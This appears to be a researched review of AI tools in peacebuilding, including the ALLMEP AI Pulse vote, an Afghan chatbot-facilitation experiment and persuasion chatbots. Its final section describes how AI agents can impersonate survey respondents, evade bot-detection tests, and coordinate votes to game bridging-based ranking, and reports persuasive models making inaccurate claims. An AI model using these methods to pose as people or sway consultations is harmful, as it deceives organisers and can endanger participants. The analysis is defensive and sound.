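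The researchers withheld separate figures for each side because they feared that people might use them to stir up division. Readers can still work out some of the figures because so few people voted. The 84% must have come from the Israeli Jews, because 42 out of 50 is 84% and no whole number out of 14 or seven gives that percentage. All seven Palestinian citizens of Israel and at least 13 of the 14 Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza must have agreed with each of the other nine statements.

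ALLMEP's *AI PULSE Phase I summary* (2024) reports some results from the separate dialogues side by side. 97% of the Israeli Jews and all of the Palestinians supported ending the war and achieving peace and regional stability. The sides differed more in emphasis, with Israeli Jews stressing relationships and trauma, and Palestinians stressing justice, self-determination and ending the occupation.

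### How much the agreement is worth

The participants came from peacebuilding organisations, so agreement on a ceasefire and mutual recognition is less surprising than it would be among the public. Tel Aviv University's *Peace Index* (2026) found in July 2026 that only 29% of Jewish Israelis supported negotiations with the Palestinian Authority. Konya and colleagues compare their results with citizens' assemblies, whose recommendations generally get 60% to 95% support. But assembly members are usually chosen by lot to resemble the public, so they start with a wider range of views.

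Further selection may have occurred between the dialogue and the vote. The joint dialogue had 138 active participants, but only about half as many people completed the vote, and those who disliked the direction of the discussion had the least reason to come back. The study also publishes results only for statements meant for outsiders, leaving out those about strategy within the peace movement, which participants also voted on. ALLMEP describes agreement across groups as generally above 60%, which suggests that some of the unpublished statements received less agreement than the ten published ones.

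There was no comparison group either. The researchers credit GPT-4 with cutting a drafting task that can take months of negotiation to a few hours. That is plausible, but nobody tested whether experienced ALLMEP staff could have written ten equally popular statements in the same time. A simple test would have been to include unlabelled human-written statements on the same ballot. An outside evaluation would have been especially useful because the researchers included people from the company and the organisation running the process. The researchers acknowledge most of these limits and call the work a case study in support of peace efforts.

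Participants' reactions were mostly positive. Several valued anonymity. According to ALLMEP, it matters particularly to Palestinians, who face political and social risks when they work with Israelis. Others found the live sessions too fast to think in, and one wanted people to be able to "speak to each other, see each other's faces", which is closer to the contact and dialogue programmes that came before AI.

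Konya and colleagues also warn that ranking by agreement across groups favours bland statements, because abstract ideas divide people less than specific ones. Several of the ten are bland in this way. Hardly anyone in a peace organisation would vote against human dignity, and a coalition against extremism is a vague idea until someone names its members.

The message on occupation and settlements is the best evidence that bridging-based ranking did not filter out everything contentious. At least 42 of 50 Israeli Jewish voters endorsed ending the occupation and the expansion of settlements, a specific position that is unpopular with much of the Israeli public. The versions of the study give different figures for the message's lowest support, 84% and 92%. ALLMEP's summary appears to list the statements in order of their ranking scores, and its order matches the first version. That is slight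 evidence for 84%.

Even this message states a goal without the terms negotiators would have to agree on, such as a border, a timetable, security arrangements and what should happen to the settlers already there. It was also addressed to residents and did not appear in the letter to world leaders, although governments are the ones that could act on it.

### The joint letter and what followed

The organisers turned the five demands into a joint letter for ALLMEP to use in briefings and advocacy. In October 2024, ALLMEP promised to deliver them to the international community, and according to the Paris Peace Forum page, the findings inform advocacy in the United States and Europe. Neither source mentions a government that changed its policy because of the letter.

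Some of the demands later came closer to being met, but ALLMEP had been pursuing them before anyone voted. ALLMEP's *Call to Action from Over 350 Organizations to the G7* (2024), dated 3 June, asked G7 leaders to recognise civil society's role in any peace process. They did so later that month, before the joint dialogue. In June 2026, Britain, Canada and Australia announced an International Fund for Israeli-Palestinian Peace, an idea ALLMEP (2026) traces to its own 2004 proposal. The vote may still have strengthened ALLMEP's case for the fund by showing support on every side.

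The war continued for more than a year after the letter. A truce in January 2025 broke down after two months. ALLMEP's *Paris Peace Forum 2025* (2025) credits President Trump's 20-point plan with securing the later ceasefire, the release of all living hostages and the freeing of Palestinian prisoners. Neither the governments nor Hamas had taken part in the dialogue, and ALLMEP does not claim that it influenced them.

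ALLMEP kept using the platform, under the name AI Pulse. In June 2025 it held a dialogue and follow-up poll with about 500 Israeli and Palestinian civil society leaders before a peace conference in Paris. Organisers combined the results with more than 80 reports and passed them to eight working groups, according to ALLMEP's *Amidst Regional Escalation, Civil Society Took Center Stage in Paris*. The conference also produced a call to action based on participants' contributions. ALLMEP's regional director handed it to the French foreign minister, and President Macron also received it. This is a much clearer route from participants to people in power than anyone has documented for the 2024 letter.

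ALLMEP's *The People’s Peace Summit* (2026) adds that many of the conference's recommendations went into the New York Declaration, a diplomatic plan for a two-state solution that 142 countries supported. But the conference drew on many sources, so it is hard to tell which recommendations came from the dialogue. ALLMEP's accounts also do not show whether the 2025 round repeated the full method of LLM drafting, joint reviews and a separate result for each side.

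Since February 2025, AI Pulse has also surveyed the wider public. ALLMEP's *It's Time 2026* (2026) reports that 74% of Israelis would support or accept a regional deal that normalises relations and establishes a Palestinian state, and that 81% of Palestinians could accept one. The Israeli figure is not directly comparable with the much lower 29% of Jewish Israelis who favour negotiations with the Palestinian Authority, because ALLMEP asked about a package that offers Israel normal relations in the region, counted people who would merely accept it, and reported on Israelis as a whole. ALLMEP's *AI Pulse* page still describes dialogue across the border between the two publics as an aspiration, so the 2024 method has not yet been tested on people who had not already chosen to work for peace.

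## AI facilitators in conversations between hostile groups

An AI facilitator is a program that takes part in a conversation between people to guide it. The Habermas Machine and Polis keep participants apart and combine what they write, but a facilitator usually works while members of both groups are talking to each other. Only one experiment with such a program seems to have taken place in a violent conflict, and it ran online in Afghanistan in 2022. Prejudice fell slightly in the discussions that had a facilitator and rose in those that did not, but much of that contrast comes from differences that existed before the discussions. Nobody has tested whether an AI facilitator reduces violence.

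### What a facilitator could add to contact

The theory of contact that the football league in Iraq put to the test goes back to the psychologist Gordon Allport, who set it out in 1954 as the contact hypothesis. Later research suggests that Allport's four conditions (equal status, a shared goal, cooperation and the backing of an authority) strengthen the effect but are not essential. In a large review from 2006, the average correlation between contact and lower prejudice was about 0.21, which means that contact accounted for roughly 4% of the variation in prejudice. A 2021 review of 23 studies of online contact found an average effect of d = 0.36. (The measure d is the difference between two groups' averages, divided by how much individuals typically vary. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.)

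Contact between groups seems to work partly by reducing anxiety. Hata, Chujo and colleagues (2026) explain in *GroupEnvoy* that people who expect the other group to judge them tend to avoid it, and when they do meet, they notice whatever fits their stereotypes. Contact can be easier in writing than in speech, because people have time to revise a message before they send it.

An AI facilitator could help with most of Allport's conditions. It can invite quiet members to speak, which makes their status more equal, and bring a drifting conversation back to the shared task. It might also stop a bad encounter from getting worse, which matters because unpleasant contact tends to affect prejudice more strongly than pleasant contact. Human facilitators already do this, but *Unveiling the Power of AI*, by the team behind the Afghan experiment, explains that facilitators whom both groups trust are extremely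 difficult to find in places like Afghanistan.

### The Afghan experiment

*E-contact facilitated by conversational agents reduces interethnic prejudice and anxiety in Afghanistan* (Sahab, Haqbeen et al., 2024) reports a study of 128 Pashtuns, Tajiks and Hazaras about nine months after the Taliban took power. The Taliban are mostly Pashtun, and ethnic tension had risen sharply. People from other ethnic groups had been killed, and Hazaras had been forced from their homes.

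The researchers formed 32 discussion groups of four, each with two Pashtuns and two people from the other ethnic groups. Men and women talked separately. Labels such as "Ms. B Tajik" hid participants' real names but showed their ethnicity. Each group first spent two hours writing a joint proposal about Afghanistan's frozen foreign assets. Over the next three days, its members drafted a policy for improving informal settlements, logging in whenever they liked. Of the 128 participants, 90 preferred this slower format.

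Eight groups talked without a facilitator and 24 had one. The facilitator was not an LLM. It followed fixed rules on a discussion platform called D-Agree:

1. It collected the comments and arranged them in a tree showing which comment answered which.
2. A small neural network labelled each comment as an issue, an idea, or an argument for or against an idea.
3. The program chose a comment and posted a message suited to its label. If someone suggested cultural exchanges, for example, it might ask what the merits of that idea were.
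4. It posted about one message for every three from the participants.

The program had no ethnic identity, and its profile picture showed the letters "AI". It only kept people working on the task; it never mentioned prejudice and could not detect prejudiced remarks.

Participants answered the same questions before the experiment, after the live session and after the three-day session. The researchers measured prejudice by asking for the closest relationship a participant would accept with someone from the other group, on a scale from marriage (1) through close friend (2) and neighbour (3) to exclusion from the country (7). The anxiety score, from 1 to 5, was the average of six answers about how the person would feel as the only member of their own group in a discussion.

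| | Before | After two hours | After three more days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudice, with the program | 3.04 | 2.94 | 2.78 |
| Prejudice, without it | 2.50 | 2.84 | 3.00 |
| Anxiety, with the program | 1.34 | 1.22 | 1.17 |
| Anxiety, without it | 1.20 | 1.24 | 1.20 |

The two trends differed by a statistically significant amount on both measures. People with the program also wrote more during the three-day session, averaging 26 ideas and 1,909 words, compared with 20 ideas and 1,504 words for the others.

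Some groups used a version of the program that asked mainly for problems, and others used one that asked mainly for solutions. The choice of version made no detectable difference to prejudice or anxiety. Sahab and colleagues suggest that participants may have seen the program as a neutral authority linked to the research institute, which would meet Allport's fourth condition, support from authorities. If so, the program's presence may have mattered more than what it wrote.

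### How much of the Afghan result to believe

Over the experiment, the change in prejudice differed by 0.76 points between the facilitated and unfacilitated groups, but most of that difference was present at the start. Participants in the facilitated groups began 0.54 points more prejudiced than the others and ended 0.22 points less prejudiced. The starting gap accounts for even more of the difference in anxiety trends, 0.14 of 0.17 points, and the gap at the end was only 0.03 points.

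The researchers assigned people at random, so the initial gap was probably luck. Neither gap was statistically significant, but even a non-significant gap can distort the result, because groups that score unusually high or low by chance tend to drift back towards the average when measured again. Drift alone would bring the two prejudice scores together without making them cross. They did cross, but with only 32 people in the unfacilitated groups, a final gap of 0.22 points could easily be chance. Adjusting for starting scores would probably put the effect between 0.22 and 0.76.

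The anxiety scores also had little room to fall. They averaged 1.34 on a scale that starts at 1, so most participants already described themselves as relaxed about the other group.

A further problem is that the researchers analysed 128 individuals, although the participants talked in fours. One rude or charming member can change how the other three feel, so four people in one conversation provide less information than four strangers. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by

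1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the group size and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from which group a person was in. If ρ were 0.2, the divisor would be 1.6 and the 128 people would count as 80. By a rough calculation, the probability of seeing a difference this large by chance would then rise from 1.2% to about 6% for prejudice, and from 4% to about 13% for anxiety. Neither would pass the usual 5% threshold. The real value of ρ is unknown.

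Sahab and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance because they were unsure whether they could do the research under the Taliban. They took the last measurement right after the three-day session, so it is unknown whether the change lasted. The participants were also far from typical, since all were aged 23 to 37, had a university degree and internet access, and spoke English well enough to hold the discussion in it. The researchers chose them deliberately to give them equal status. However, an average score near 3 means that they would already accept the other group as neighbours, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who would not.

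The rise in prejudice without the program was not significant on its own (p = 0.069), but it is worth taking seriously. It fits the Kabul waiting-room experiment, where unstructured contact made people less generous. But unguided online contact does not always backfire. In *Reducing Prejudice and Support for Religious Nationalism Through Conversations on WhatsApp*, Majumdar (2026) paired Hindus and Muslims in India for five days of chat without AI. The conversations reduced both prejudice and support for religious nationalism.

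### Facilitators built on language models

Unlike the Afghan program, an LLM could notice an insult, follow an argument and reply in several languages. The largest test of LLM facilitators in live conversation so far, by Google DeepMind, did not involve hostile groups. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 people, in groups of three, to discuss how to divide real money among charities. Each discussion lasted up to five minutes. In the larger of two studies, with 675 people, Gemini 2.5 Flash facilitated some discussions by summarising and others by asking questions when it detected a problem, such as people agreeing without giving reasons. Other discussions had no facilitator.

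Facilitation did not significantly increase agreement, but there was little room for an increase because the typical group reached the maximum agreement score anyway. The findings on participation are more informative because a ceiling does not explain them. Participants often praised the facilitators for making sure that everyone was heard, yet turns were no more evenly shared. Variance in the number of turns within a group was 2.22 with no facilitator, 2.39 with the summariser and 2.14 with the questioner. People took slightly fewer turns when an AI was present, 14 per discussion instead of 15. In the smaller study, where the models had only brief instructions, Gemini wrote an average of 539 words per discussion, while the three people together wrote 116.

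Participants' feedback can be misleading, because the weaker side in a conversation between hostile groups might feel included while speaking no more than before. Evaluators could easily check for this by counting each side's turns and words.

The facilitators also changed how groups divided the money. Groups gave one charity, the Global Fund for Women, 5.5 percentage points less with the questioner and 3.8 points less with the summariser than they did without a facilitator. The transcripts suggest this happened because the AI gave unusual proposals extra weight by restating them. Parisi and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so the figures are tentative. But the mechanism is plausible, and mediators should take it seriously, because a neutral-sounding summary that repeats one side's extreme opening demand could make that demand the reference point for the rest of the talks.

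Real hostility is harder to study, so researchers have turned to recorded arguments. Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025), in *From Moderation to Mediation*, collected 737 arguments from Reddit, on subjects from parenting to religion. Twelve language models analysed the arguments and wrote messages meant to calm the participants. Another language model graded the results, and the averages ranged from about 7.8 to 8.4 out of 10.

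No real user saw these messages. For six of the models, the researchers had another language model predict how the people quarrelling would have replied. Scores for hostile language ranged from 25 to 40 depending on which model had mediated, but argumentativeness hardly varied. The results table compares the six mediators only with each other and gives no score for the same quarrels without mediation, so it doesn't show the reduction in toxicity that Li and colleagues describe. A simulated Reddit user may also be much easier to calm than a real one. The study is useful for comparing models, but it can't show that any of them would end a quarrel.

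### Speaking for a group that is not there

Sometimes two groups cannot talk because it is dangerous or they have no common language. GroupEnvoy is a chatbot that represents the absent group. Hata and colleagues first recorded three Chinese students in Japan discussing how to reduce friction in an international dormitory. They gave Gemini 3 Pro the transcript and the students' introductions and plan. The chatbot then joined discussions among Japanese students working on the same problem.

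The chatbot's instructions barred it from endorsing proposals that contradicted the Chinese students' views, because an overly agreeable chatbot would go along with whatever the Japanese students said. It also had to say when it was inferring an opinion the Chinese students had not expressed. Two of the Chinese students later checked all 30 of its replies against what they had said or believed.

Nine Japanese students talked with the chatbot GroupEnvoy, and eight read the same material as a document. On a seven-point scale, anxiety about Chinese students fell by 1.17 points with the chatbot and 0.34 with the document. Participants' sense that they understood the Chinese students' viewpoint rose by 1.52 points with the chatbot and 0.82 with the document. None of the differences between the two conditions was statistically significant. With only 17 people in six groups, an effect would have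 had to be very large to reach significance, so the result is not evidence that the chatbot works better than the document, and is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

Participants in both conditions improved on most measures, which suggests that a well-made document might produce much of the benefit. But the study had no control group that received neither, and people who have just spent half an hour on another group's opinions may feel they ought to report some change. In interviews, participants who had read the document empathized more with the Chinese students' experiences, while those who had used the chatbot thought more about how the Chinese students saw them. Some relied on GroupEnvoy for the other side's view instead of trying to imagine it themselves. Its replies also tended to sound like a group rather than three particular people, which is a drawback if contact works by helping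 people see members of the other group as individuals.

The dormitory scenario was fictional and did not involve a war. In a violent conflict, three volunteers could not represent an entire people, and even one invented concession could cause serious harm.

### Rewording what people say to each other

An AI can also help people write their messages without joining the conversation itself. Argyle and colleagues popularized this approach in 2023 with an experiment in which Americans who disagreed about gun control chatted online. GPT-3 offered some of them more polite or understanding versions of their messages. Their partners reported better conversations and more respect for the other side's right to its opinion. The experiment did not change participants' views on gun control, and was not intended to.

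Later work examines what AI help should aim at, a question that better models do not settle even though GPT-3 is long obsolete. *Relational AI* reports an experiment with 482 people who talked to a partner with similar or opposing views. Some received personalised suggestions that matched their own opinions and style, while others received suggestions in a style adapted to whether the partner was on their side. Each pair then played a game that measured how much they trusted each other. People normally cooperate less with opponents, and the personalised suggestions widened this gap, while those adapted to the partner closed it.

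*AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) makes a similar comparison. Over 60 sessions, 557 people discussed political topics and could move between groups. GPT-4o based its suggestions either on the writer's own position alone or on the other members' positions as well. The study mainly found that AI help can make people less likely to sort themselves into like-minded groups.

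These results matter because a writing assistant ordinarily serves the person using it. If each side in a conflict uses one to argue its case more effectively, trust between them may fall even though every message is better written.

### Chatbots that persuade one person at a time

Many more experiments have tested chatbots that talk to one person alone. This isn't mediation, because the chatbot is designed to persuade that person of a set conclusion, and the other group neither hears the conversation nor agrees to anything. Such a chatbot could still help prevent violence caused by false beliefs, such as a riot started by a rumour about another community.

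For *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,224 Americans who believed at least one such theory. Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued with some of them about the evidence they had given for their belief. Others talked to it about working from home, and the rest read a short notice that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory.

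The debate reduced belief by 13.1 points more than the unrelated chat on a 100-point scale (d = 0.64). It also reduced belief by 9.3 points more than the notice, which suggests that the arguments mattered and that participants were not just saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. About 49% of the effect remained after five or six weeks. The debate was somewhat less effective with the most committed believers.

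Changing a belief about Jews did not generally change feelings towards them. Average favourability rose by less than one point, which could be chance. Among the 266 participants who started with an unfavourable view, it rose by 7.3 points. The researchers estimate that about half of this gain lasted until the follow-up, but the conditions no longer differed significantly at that point when directly compared.

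Chatbots can also move people towards the middle on political questions. The economist Johannes Walter reports two experiments in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (2025). In one, 811 Americans spent up to six minutes discussing aid to Ukraine with GPT-4o. The model argued to some of them for keeping aid at its current level, the midpoint of a seven-point scale, and tried to leave the others' opinions unchanged. The persuasive version moved people towards the midpoint on average (d ≈ 0.42), though most did not move at all. The effect was still significant a month later in a survey disguised as an unrelated study. Participants came to understand their opponents slightly better, but did not like them any more than before.

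The other experiment, on immigration, compared the chatbot with paid human persuaders and a plain list of the same arguments. Opinions moved towards the centre by roughly 10% in all three conditions, with no significant difference. The experiment had no untreated group and excluded everyone who started at the midpoint, so some of the movement may be people answering less extremely the second time. People enjoyed the chatbot most. If a list works as well, the chatbot's main advantage may be that people are willing to spend time with it.

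Other experiments tried to change how opponents feel about each other. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, had a chatbot play a Democrat or a Republican in conversations with 1,983 Americans. They measured how much warmer people felt towards their own party than towards the other one. Compared with talking to an ally who agreed with them, talking to an opponent who agreed narrowed this gap by 5.3 points, or 11%. Talking to an ally who disagreed narrowed it by 3.1 points, mainly because people felt less warmly towards their own party. Both effects had disappeared when they were measured again at least four weeks later.

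*Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) found in two experiments with 1,035 people that even chatbots arguing directly against someone's strongest opinions can soften them. The short-term effect on stated opinions looks real, because it has appeared with different models, topics and research teams. How long it lasts varies a great deal, and nearly all the evidence comes from Americans who were in no danger from the people they were asked about.

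### Did anyone act differently?

Several of these studies measured behaviour as well as opinions, and the persuasion experiments found no clear effect on behaviour. After the Ukraine conversations, participants could copy a message to send to their representative in Congress, but too few did so to reveal any difference. In the immigration experiment, participants could share a dollar with someone who held the opposite view, and they gave between 20 and 25 cents on average, whichever treatment they had received.

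Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst (2026), in *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?*, found a similar gap between stated willingness to help and actual behavior. GPT-4o talked with 658 white Americans about Latin American immigrants. In some conversations, it presented the immigrants either simply as fellow Americans or as both Americans and Latin Americans. Participants in those conversations became less likely to see the immigrants as a separate group and said they were more willing to help them, but the conversations had no significant direct effect on their behavior.

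Studies in which people talked to each other, such as *Relational AI* with its trust game, produced the better behavioural results. This is consistent with the contact hypothesis, though the comparison is loose because people played the game with the partner they had just met. Trusting one particular opponent is easier than treating strangers from that opponent's side better, as the football league in Iraq showed.

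The Afghan experiment recorded how much participants wrote, but nothing they did outside the discussion. The researchers could have measured behaviour, the fourth rung of the outcome ladder, at little extra cost. They could have invited participants to donate part of the $30 each received to a charity serving the other group, or to join another mixed discussion without pay. None of these studies measured threats, assaults or killings.

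## Manipulation, surveillance and use by one side

Most of the experiments with facilitators and drafting tools had cooperative participants and were run by organisers with no stake in the result. In a war, governments and armed groups have strong reasons to interfere. They may want to make a proposal look popular, suppress one that threatens them, or find out who is talking to the enemy. Spying on participants has led to reprisals in Myanmar. Researchers have shown that fake participants and coordinated voting can distort online surveys and rankings, but the organisers of the Libyan, Yemeni and Sudanese consultations have not reported either problem.

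| Stage | What could go wrong | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations | Organisers or a host government fill the list with supporters | Allegations about a conference in Sudan |
| Questions | The wording is loaded, or nobody asks about the main dispute | Feared |
| Accounts | One actor runs many accounts | Observed in paid surveys, feared in peace consultations |
| Estimates and ranking | Coordinated votes raise or bury a statement | Simulations, some with real data from X |
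| Summary | The model's wording favours one side | Observed in tests of AI drafting |
| Raw data | Someone identifies participants and punishes them | Observed in Myanmar |

### Invitations and questions

According to Wählisch and Kufus, the UN's Libyan dialogues began with an open call to the public. Anyone can answer such a call under a false identity. A closed list like the one for Yemen keeps strangers out, but whoever draws it up can leave out critics. Organisers can limit such exclusion by letting each side nominate some participants and by publishing how many people they invited from each region and political movement.

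Whoever writes the questions can shape the result without falsifying any answers. Suppose a consultation asks which ministry should oversee the merger of two armies. People who oppose the merger have nowhere to say so, and a report could later present their answers as support for it. This is hard to detect because every answer is genuine. The best defence is for people from each side to review the questions beforehand, as they did in the Israeli-Palestinian process of 2024.

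### How a few false accounts change a result

Suppose 30 people take part in a consultation and 12 of them (40%) agree with a statement. If someone adds seven false accounts that all agree, the minority view becomes a majority one, with 19 out of 37 in agreement. If they add 30, agreement rises to 70%, or 42 out of 60.

The number of false accounts needed is

k = N × (q − p) / (1 − q)

where N is the number of real participants, p is the true rate of agreement and q is the rate the attacker wants. The number grows in proportion to N, so moving 1,000 people's result from 40% to 70% would take 1,000 false accounts.

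Max-min agreement depends only on the least supportive group, so an attacker can target a small group, where each vote has more weight. In the 2024 process, only seven Palestinian citizens of Israel voted on all ten statements. If four false accounts had joined them and rejected a statement that all seven supported, agreement in that group would have fallen from 100% to 64%. The same four accounts would have lowered unanimous agreement among all 71 voters only to 95%. Blocking a proposal is also easier than promoting one, because an attacker can block it by lowering agreement in one group but must raise agreement in every reluctant group to promote it.

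The rule that protects minorities from being outvoted therefore also makes them the best target. Organisers can require a group to be a minimum size before its result can block a statement, but this would remove protection from the smallest minorities. It is safer to keep the rule and check the members of small groups more carefully.

### AI survey respondents

Running 30 convincing accounts used to take a lot of human work. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that automates this work. It gives each false respondent an age, income, education and home state, stores their earlier answers, and imitates human reading times and typing errors. It failed only 10 of 6,000 attention checks, questions meant to catch careless people and simple bots.

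Westwood then added one sentence telling the program never to answer negatively about China. The share of its respondents who named China as America's main military rival fell from 86.3% to 11.7%. Westwood also looked at seven national polls, averaging about 1,600 respondents each, from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. Between 10 and 52 false respondents would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead. An attacker would still have to get the false respondents onto a survey panel, and the pollster would have to select them.

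A later study, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026), measured how common such respondents might be by giving a survey with hidden AI tests to 211 people in person and to users of seven online platforms. The five best tests used typing rhythm, tasks that are easy for an AI but hard for a person, or instructions that only software could read. Only 2.4% of the people tested in person failed any of these five, compared with between 6% and 41% on the platforms. On the platform with the most failures, respondents rated using AI to fill in surveys as much more ethical than the people tested in person did, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers removed the suspect answers.

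People as well as AI agents cause failures, some by using a chatbot to write their answers and others by posing as someone else. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a global trade in survey-taking in which people buy and sell worker identities on Facebook.

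Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood overstates the danger and treats separate risks as one. One of these researchers works for Prolific, a survey platform, and another used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a study whose answer is "not yet", and two of that study's authors are also Prolific employees. The company's interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and Prolific had the lowest failure rate in Zhang and colleagues' independent comparison. Fraud of some kind is common in any case. *Safeguarding Online Research in Eating Disorders Against Fraud* cites a review in which 18 of 23 online health studies had received fraudulent responses.

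One expert who knew all of Zhang and colleagues' tests built an agent that beat every test it tried to evade. The agent cost $6.23 per survey to run, while participants earned $1, so a fraudster would lose money, which Zhang and colleagues find somewhat reassuring. But that loss would do little to deter a government or militia from interfering in a peace consultation, because it would not be doing so for the payment. At that price, running the 30 false accounts in the example would cost about $187, plus set-up costs. The tests caught every agent whose designer did not know what the tests were, so organisers should keep their tests secret and change them often.

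False participants could do more damage in a live discussion, because they can influence real people as well as add votes. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents took part as ordinary members rather than mediators. Groups could converge strongly, but on expressions that were more abstract and drew less on human experience. Outside observers may not be able to tell such a consensus from one that people reached by themselves.

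### What identity checks cost

The obvious defence is to check each participant's identity. *Exploring Methods to Mitigate Fraud in Web-Based Surveys* describes how a team surveying Australian doctors and nurses received more than 300 responses in four days, submitted in batches, with names that did not match the email addresses. The team began checking each person's name and workplace postcode against the public register of health professionals. Of the 5,598 people who started its three surveys, 45.5% either could not be verified or did not continue.

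Identity checks are more dangerous in a war than they are for Australian nurses, because a list of people who discussed peace with the enemy could become a list of targets. Checks would also drive away the people who are most afraid, leaving a consultation dominated by those who feel safe, often because they support whoever controls the area. But the UN and CMI's practice of not storing phone numbers or IP addresses makes it harder to notice when one person is using several accounts. Wählisch and Kufus found that some participants want to speak under their own names, so organisers can offer that option.

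One compromise is for a trusted local organisation to meet people in person and give each a random, single-use code, without recording who received which code. The organisers would then know that each code belonged to a real person, but not who that person was. The local organisation could still cheat by giving extra codes to its friends, so the organisers would have to compare the number of codes with the number of people who came.

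Another option is to avoid relying on volunteers. According to *Public opinion trends in American society*, AI respondents are a much smaller threat when researchers choose whom to approach, and almost no threat in face-to-face interviews. A mediator could compare an online result with a small face-to-face survey, if interviewers can work safely in the area.

### Coordinated voting

Bridging-based ranking is harder to manipulate than a simple vote count, because a thousand accounts that always vote alike look like a single camp. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), four of whom work on Community Notes at X's parent company, show how attackers could get around this protection in Community Notes. Because the system infers viewpoints from past ratings, attackers can make some accounts rate like left-wing users and others like right-wing users for a while, then have all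 of them support the same note. The system will treat this as agreement between opponents.

The researchers simulated the first step with 100 false accounts that each rated 100 real notes. The accounts ended up spread across most of the range of viewpoints. The researchers then calculated how many extra ratings it would take to get a poorly scoring note published. Fewer than ten were enough for up to 10.7% of notes with scores below the median. These figures apply only to the core formula. X has other protections and has added new ones in response to the study.

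Raters may be able to suppress a statement without coordinating. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) simulated 10,750 people rating 20,000 notes. When about 12% of the raters consistently marked down notes they considered helpful, every note the system published was unhelpful. The system's filter compares raters with the consensus, and it no longer removed the bad raters because they had shifted that consensus. With a realistic number of ratings per note, the system left more than 40% of helpful notes unpublished even when every rater was honest.

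A peace consultation is much smaller than X, so an armed movement could supply 12% of the participants by asking its real supporters to join. Identity checks would not stop this, because none of the accounts would be false. People already do something similar without being told to. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites evidence that Community Notes contributors disproportionately rate and flag content they disagree with. It also points out that nobody has formally stated what bridging-based ranking guarantees, so a mediator cannot look up how many hostile voters a result can withstand.

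Selvam and colleagues count the smallest number of extra ratings that would get a note published. Organisers of a consultation could likewise report beside each statement how many extra votes in the smallest group would reverse the result. If four votes would reverse it, a mediator should treat the statement as a suggestion to explore and not as the will of that group.

Publishing the votes and the code lets outsiders check the result, but it also lets attackers rehearse their attacks. X publishes its ratings after 48 hours, and the attack in *Gaming Consensus* relies on those data. A two-week consultation could wait until voting has closed before publishing its votes.

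### Biased summaries and simulated participants

A language model can bias a result without anyone intending it. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports that models from several popular families systematically bias texts on contested topics in one direction when they draft or improve them. In its simulations, these biases grew as people influenced each other through a social network. In a peace process, a slight bias in a summary could have a large effect if every delegate reads it. Organisers can have models from different companies summarise the same answers, and ask a reader from each side to check any differences against the original answers before a final vote on the text.

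The risk is greater if organisers use models to stand in for people who are missing. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, took 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle and replaced each person with an AI agent that started from that person's original answer. The agent groups reached full consensus more often than the human groups, by 34 percentage points in chat mode and 44 points in reasoning mode. About a fifth of the people never posted, while the agents almost always did, but the gap was nearly the same when Shao matched the two for participation. If this also holds for political disputes, a mediator who tests a draft on simulated citizens will overestimate how acceptable it is.

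### Leaks and reprisals

Wählisch and Kufus cite research reporting that cyber units linked to the military in Myanmar infiltrated activists' online forums, tracked peace dialogues there and used participants' data to retaliate. They also cite Russian-linked attacks on Ukrainian government servers, communication platforms and online tools for civic engagement. Surveillance and reprisals have therefore been observed, but Wählisch and Kufus do not say how many people in Myanmar suffered or what happened to them.

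An enemy can identify participants without knowing their names. Suppose the organisers of a dialogue with 500 people record each person's age band, gender, region and ethnic group. With five age bands, two genders, 20 regions and four ethnic groups, there are 800 possible combinations, so many participants would be the only person with theirs. Someone with access to the raw data and some local knowledge could work out who they were and read everything they wrote. Published results can also reveal votes. If a report shows 100% agreement with a statement in a group of seven, anyone who knows who took part can tell how each member voted.

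Organisers can collect fewer details, use broader categories, delete voice recordings after transcribing them, and publish results for small groups only as ranges. These measures conflict with demands for detailed breakdowns showing whether minorities agree. Where reprisals are likely, safety should come first, even if the published results become harder to check.

Training may also help. CMI has worked with WithSecure, a Finnish cybersecurity company, and runs an online course on digital risks for mediators together with the UN and the Cyber Peace Institute. It is also writing a code of conduct for using AI with sensitive conflict data. Wählisch and Kufus do not report whether any of this has prevented a breach.

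### Chatbots that lobby participants

A party could also try to change real participants' minds before they vote. A chatbot that can weaken belief in an antisemitic conspiracy theory could promote a militia's demands just as well. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults. The average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, and the researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move them by 15.9. In one experiment, 36–42% of the effect remained a month later.

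Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. The models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In the most persuasive conditions, about 30% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

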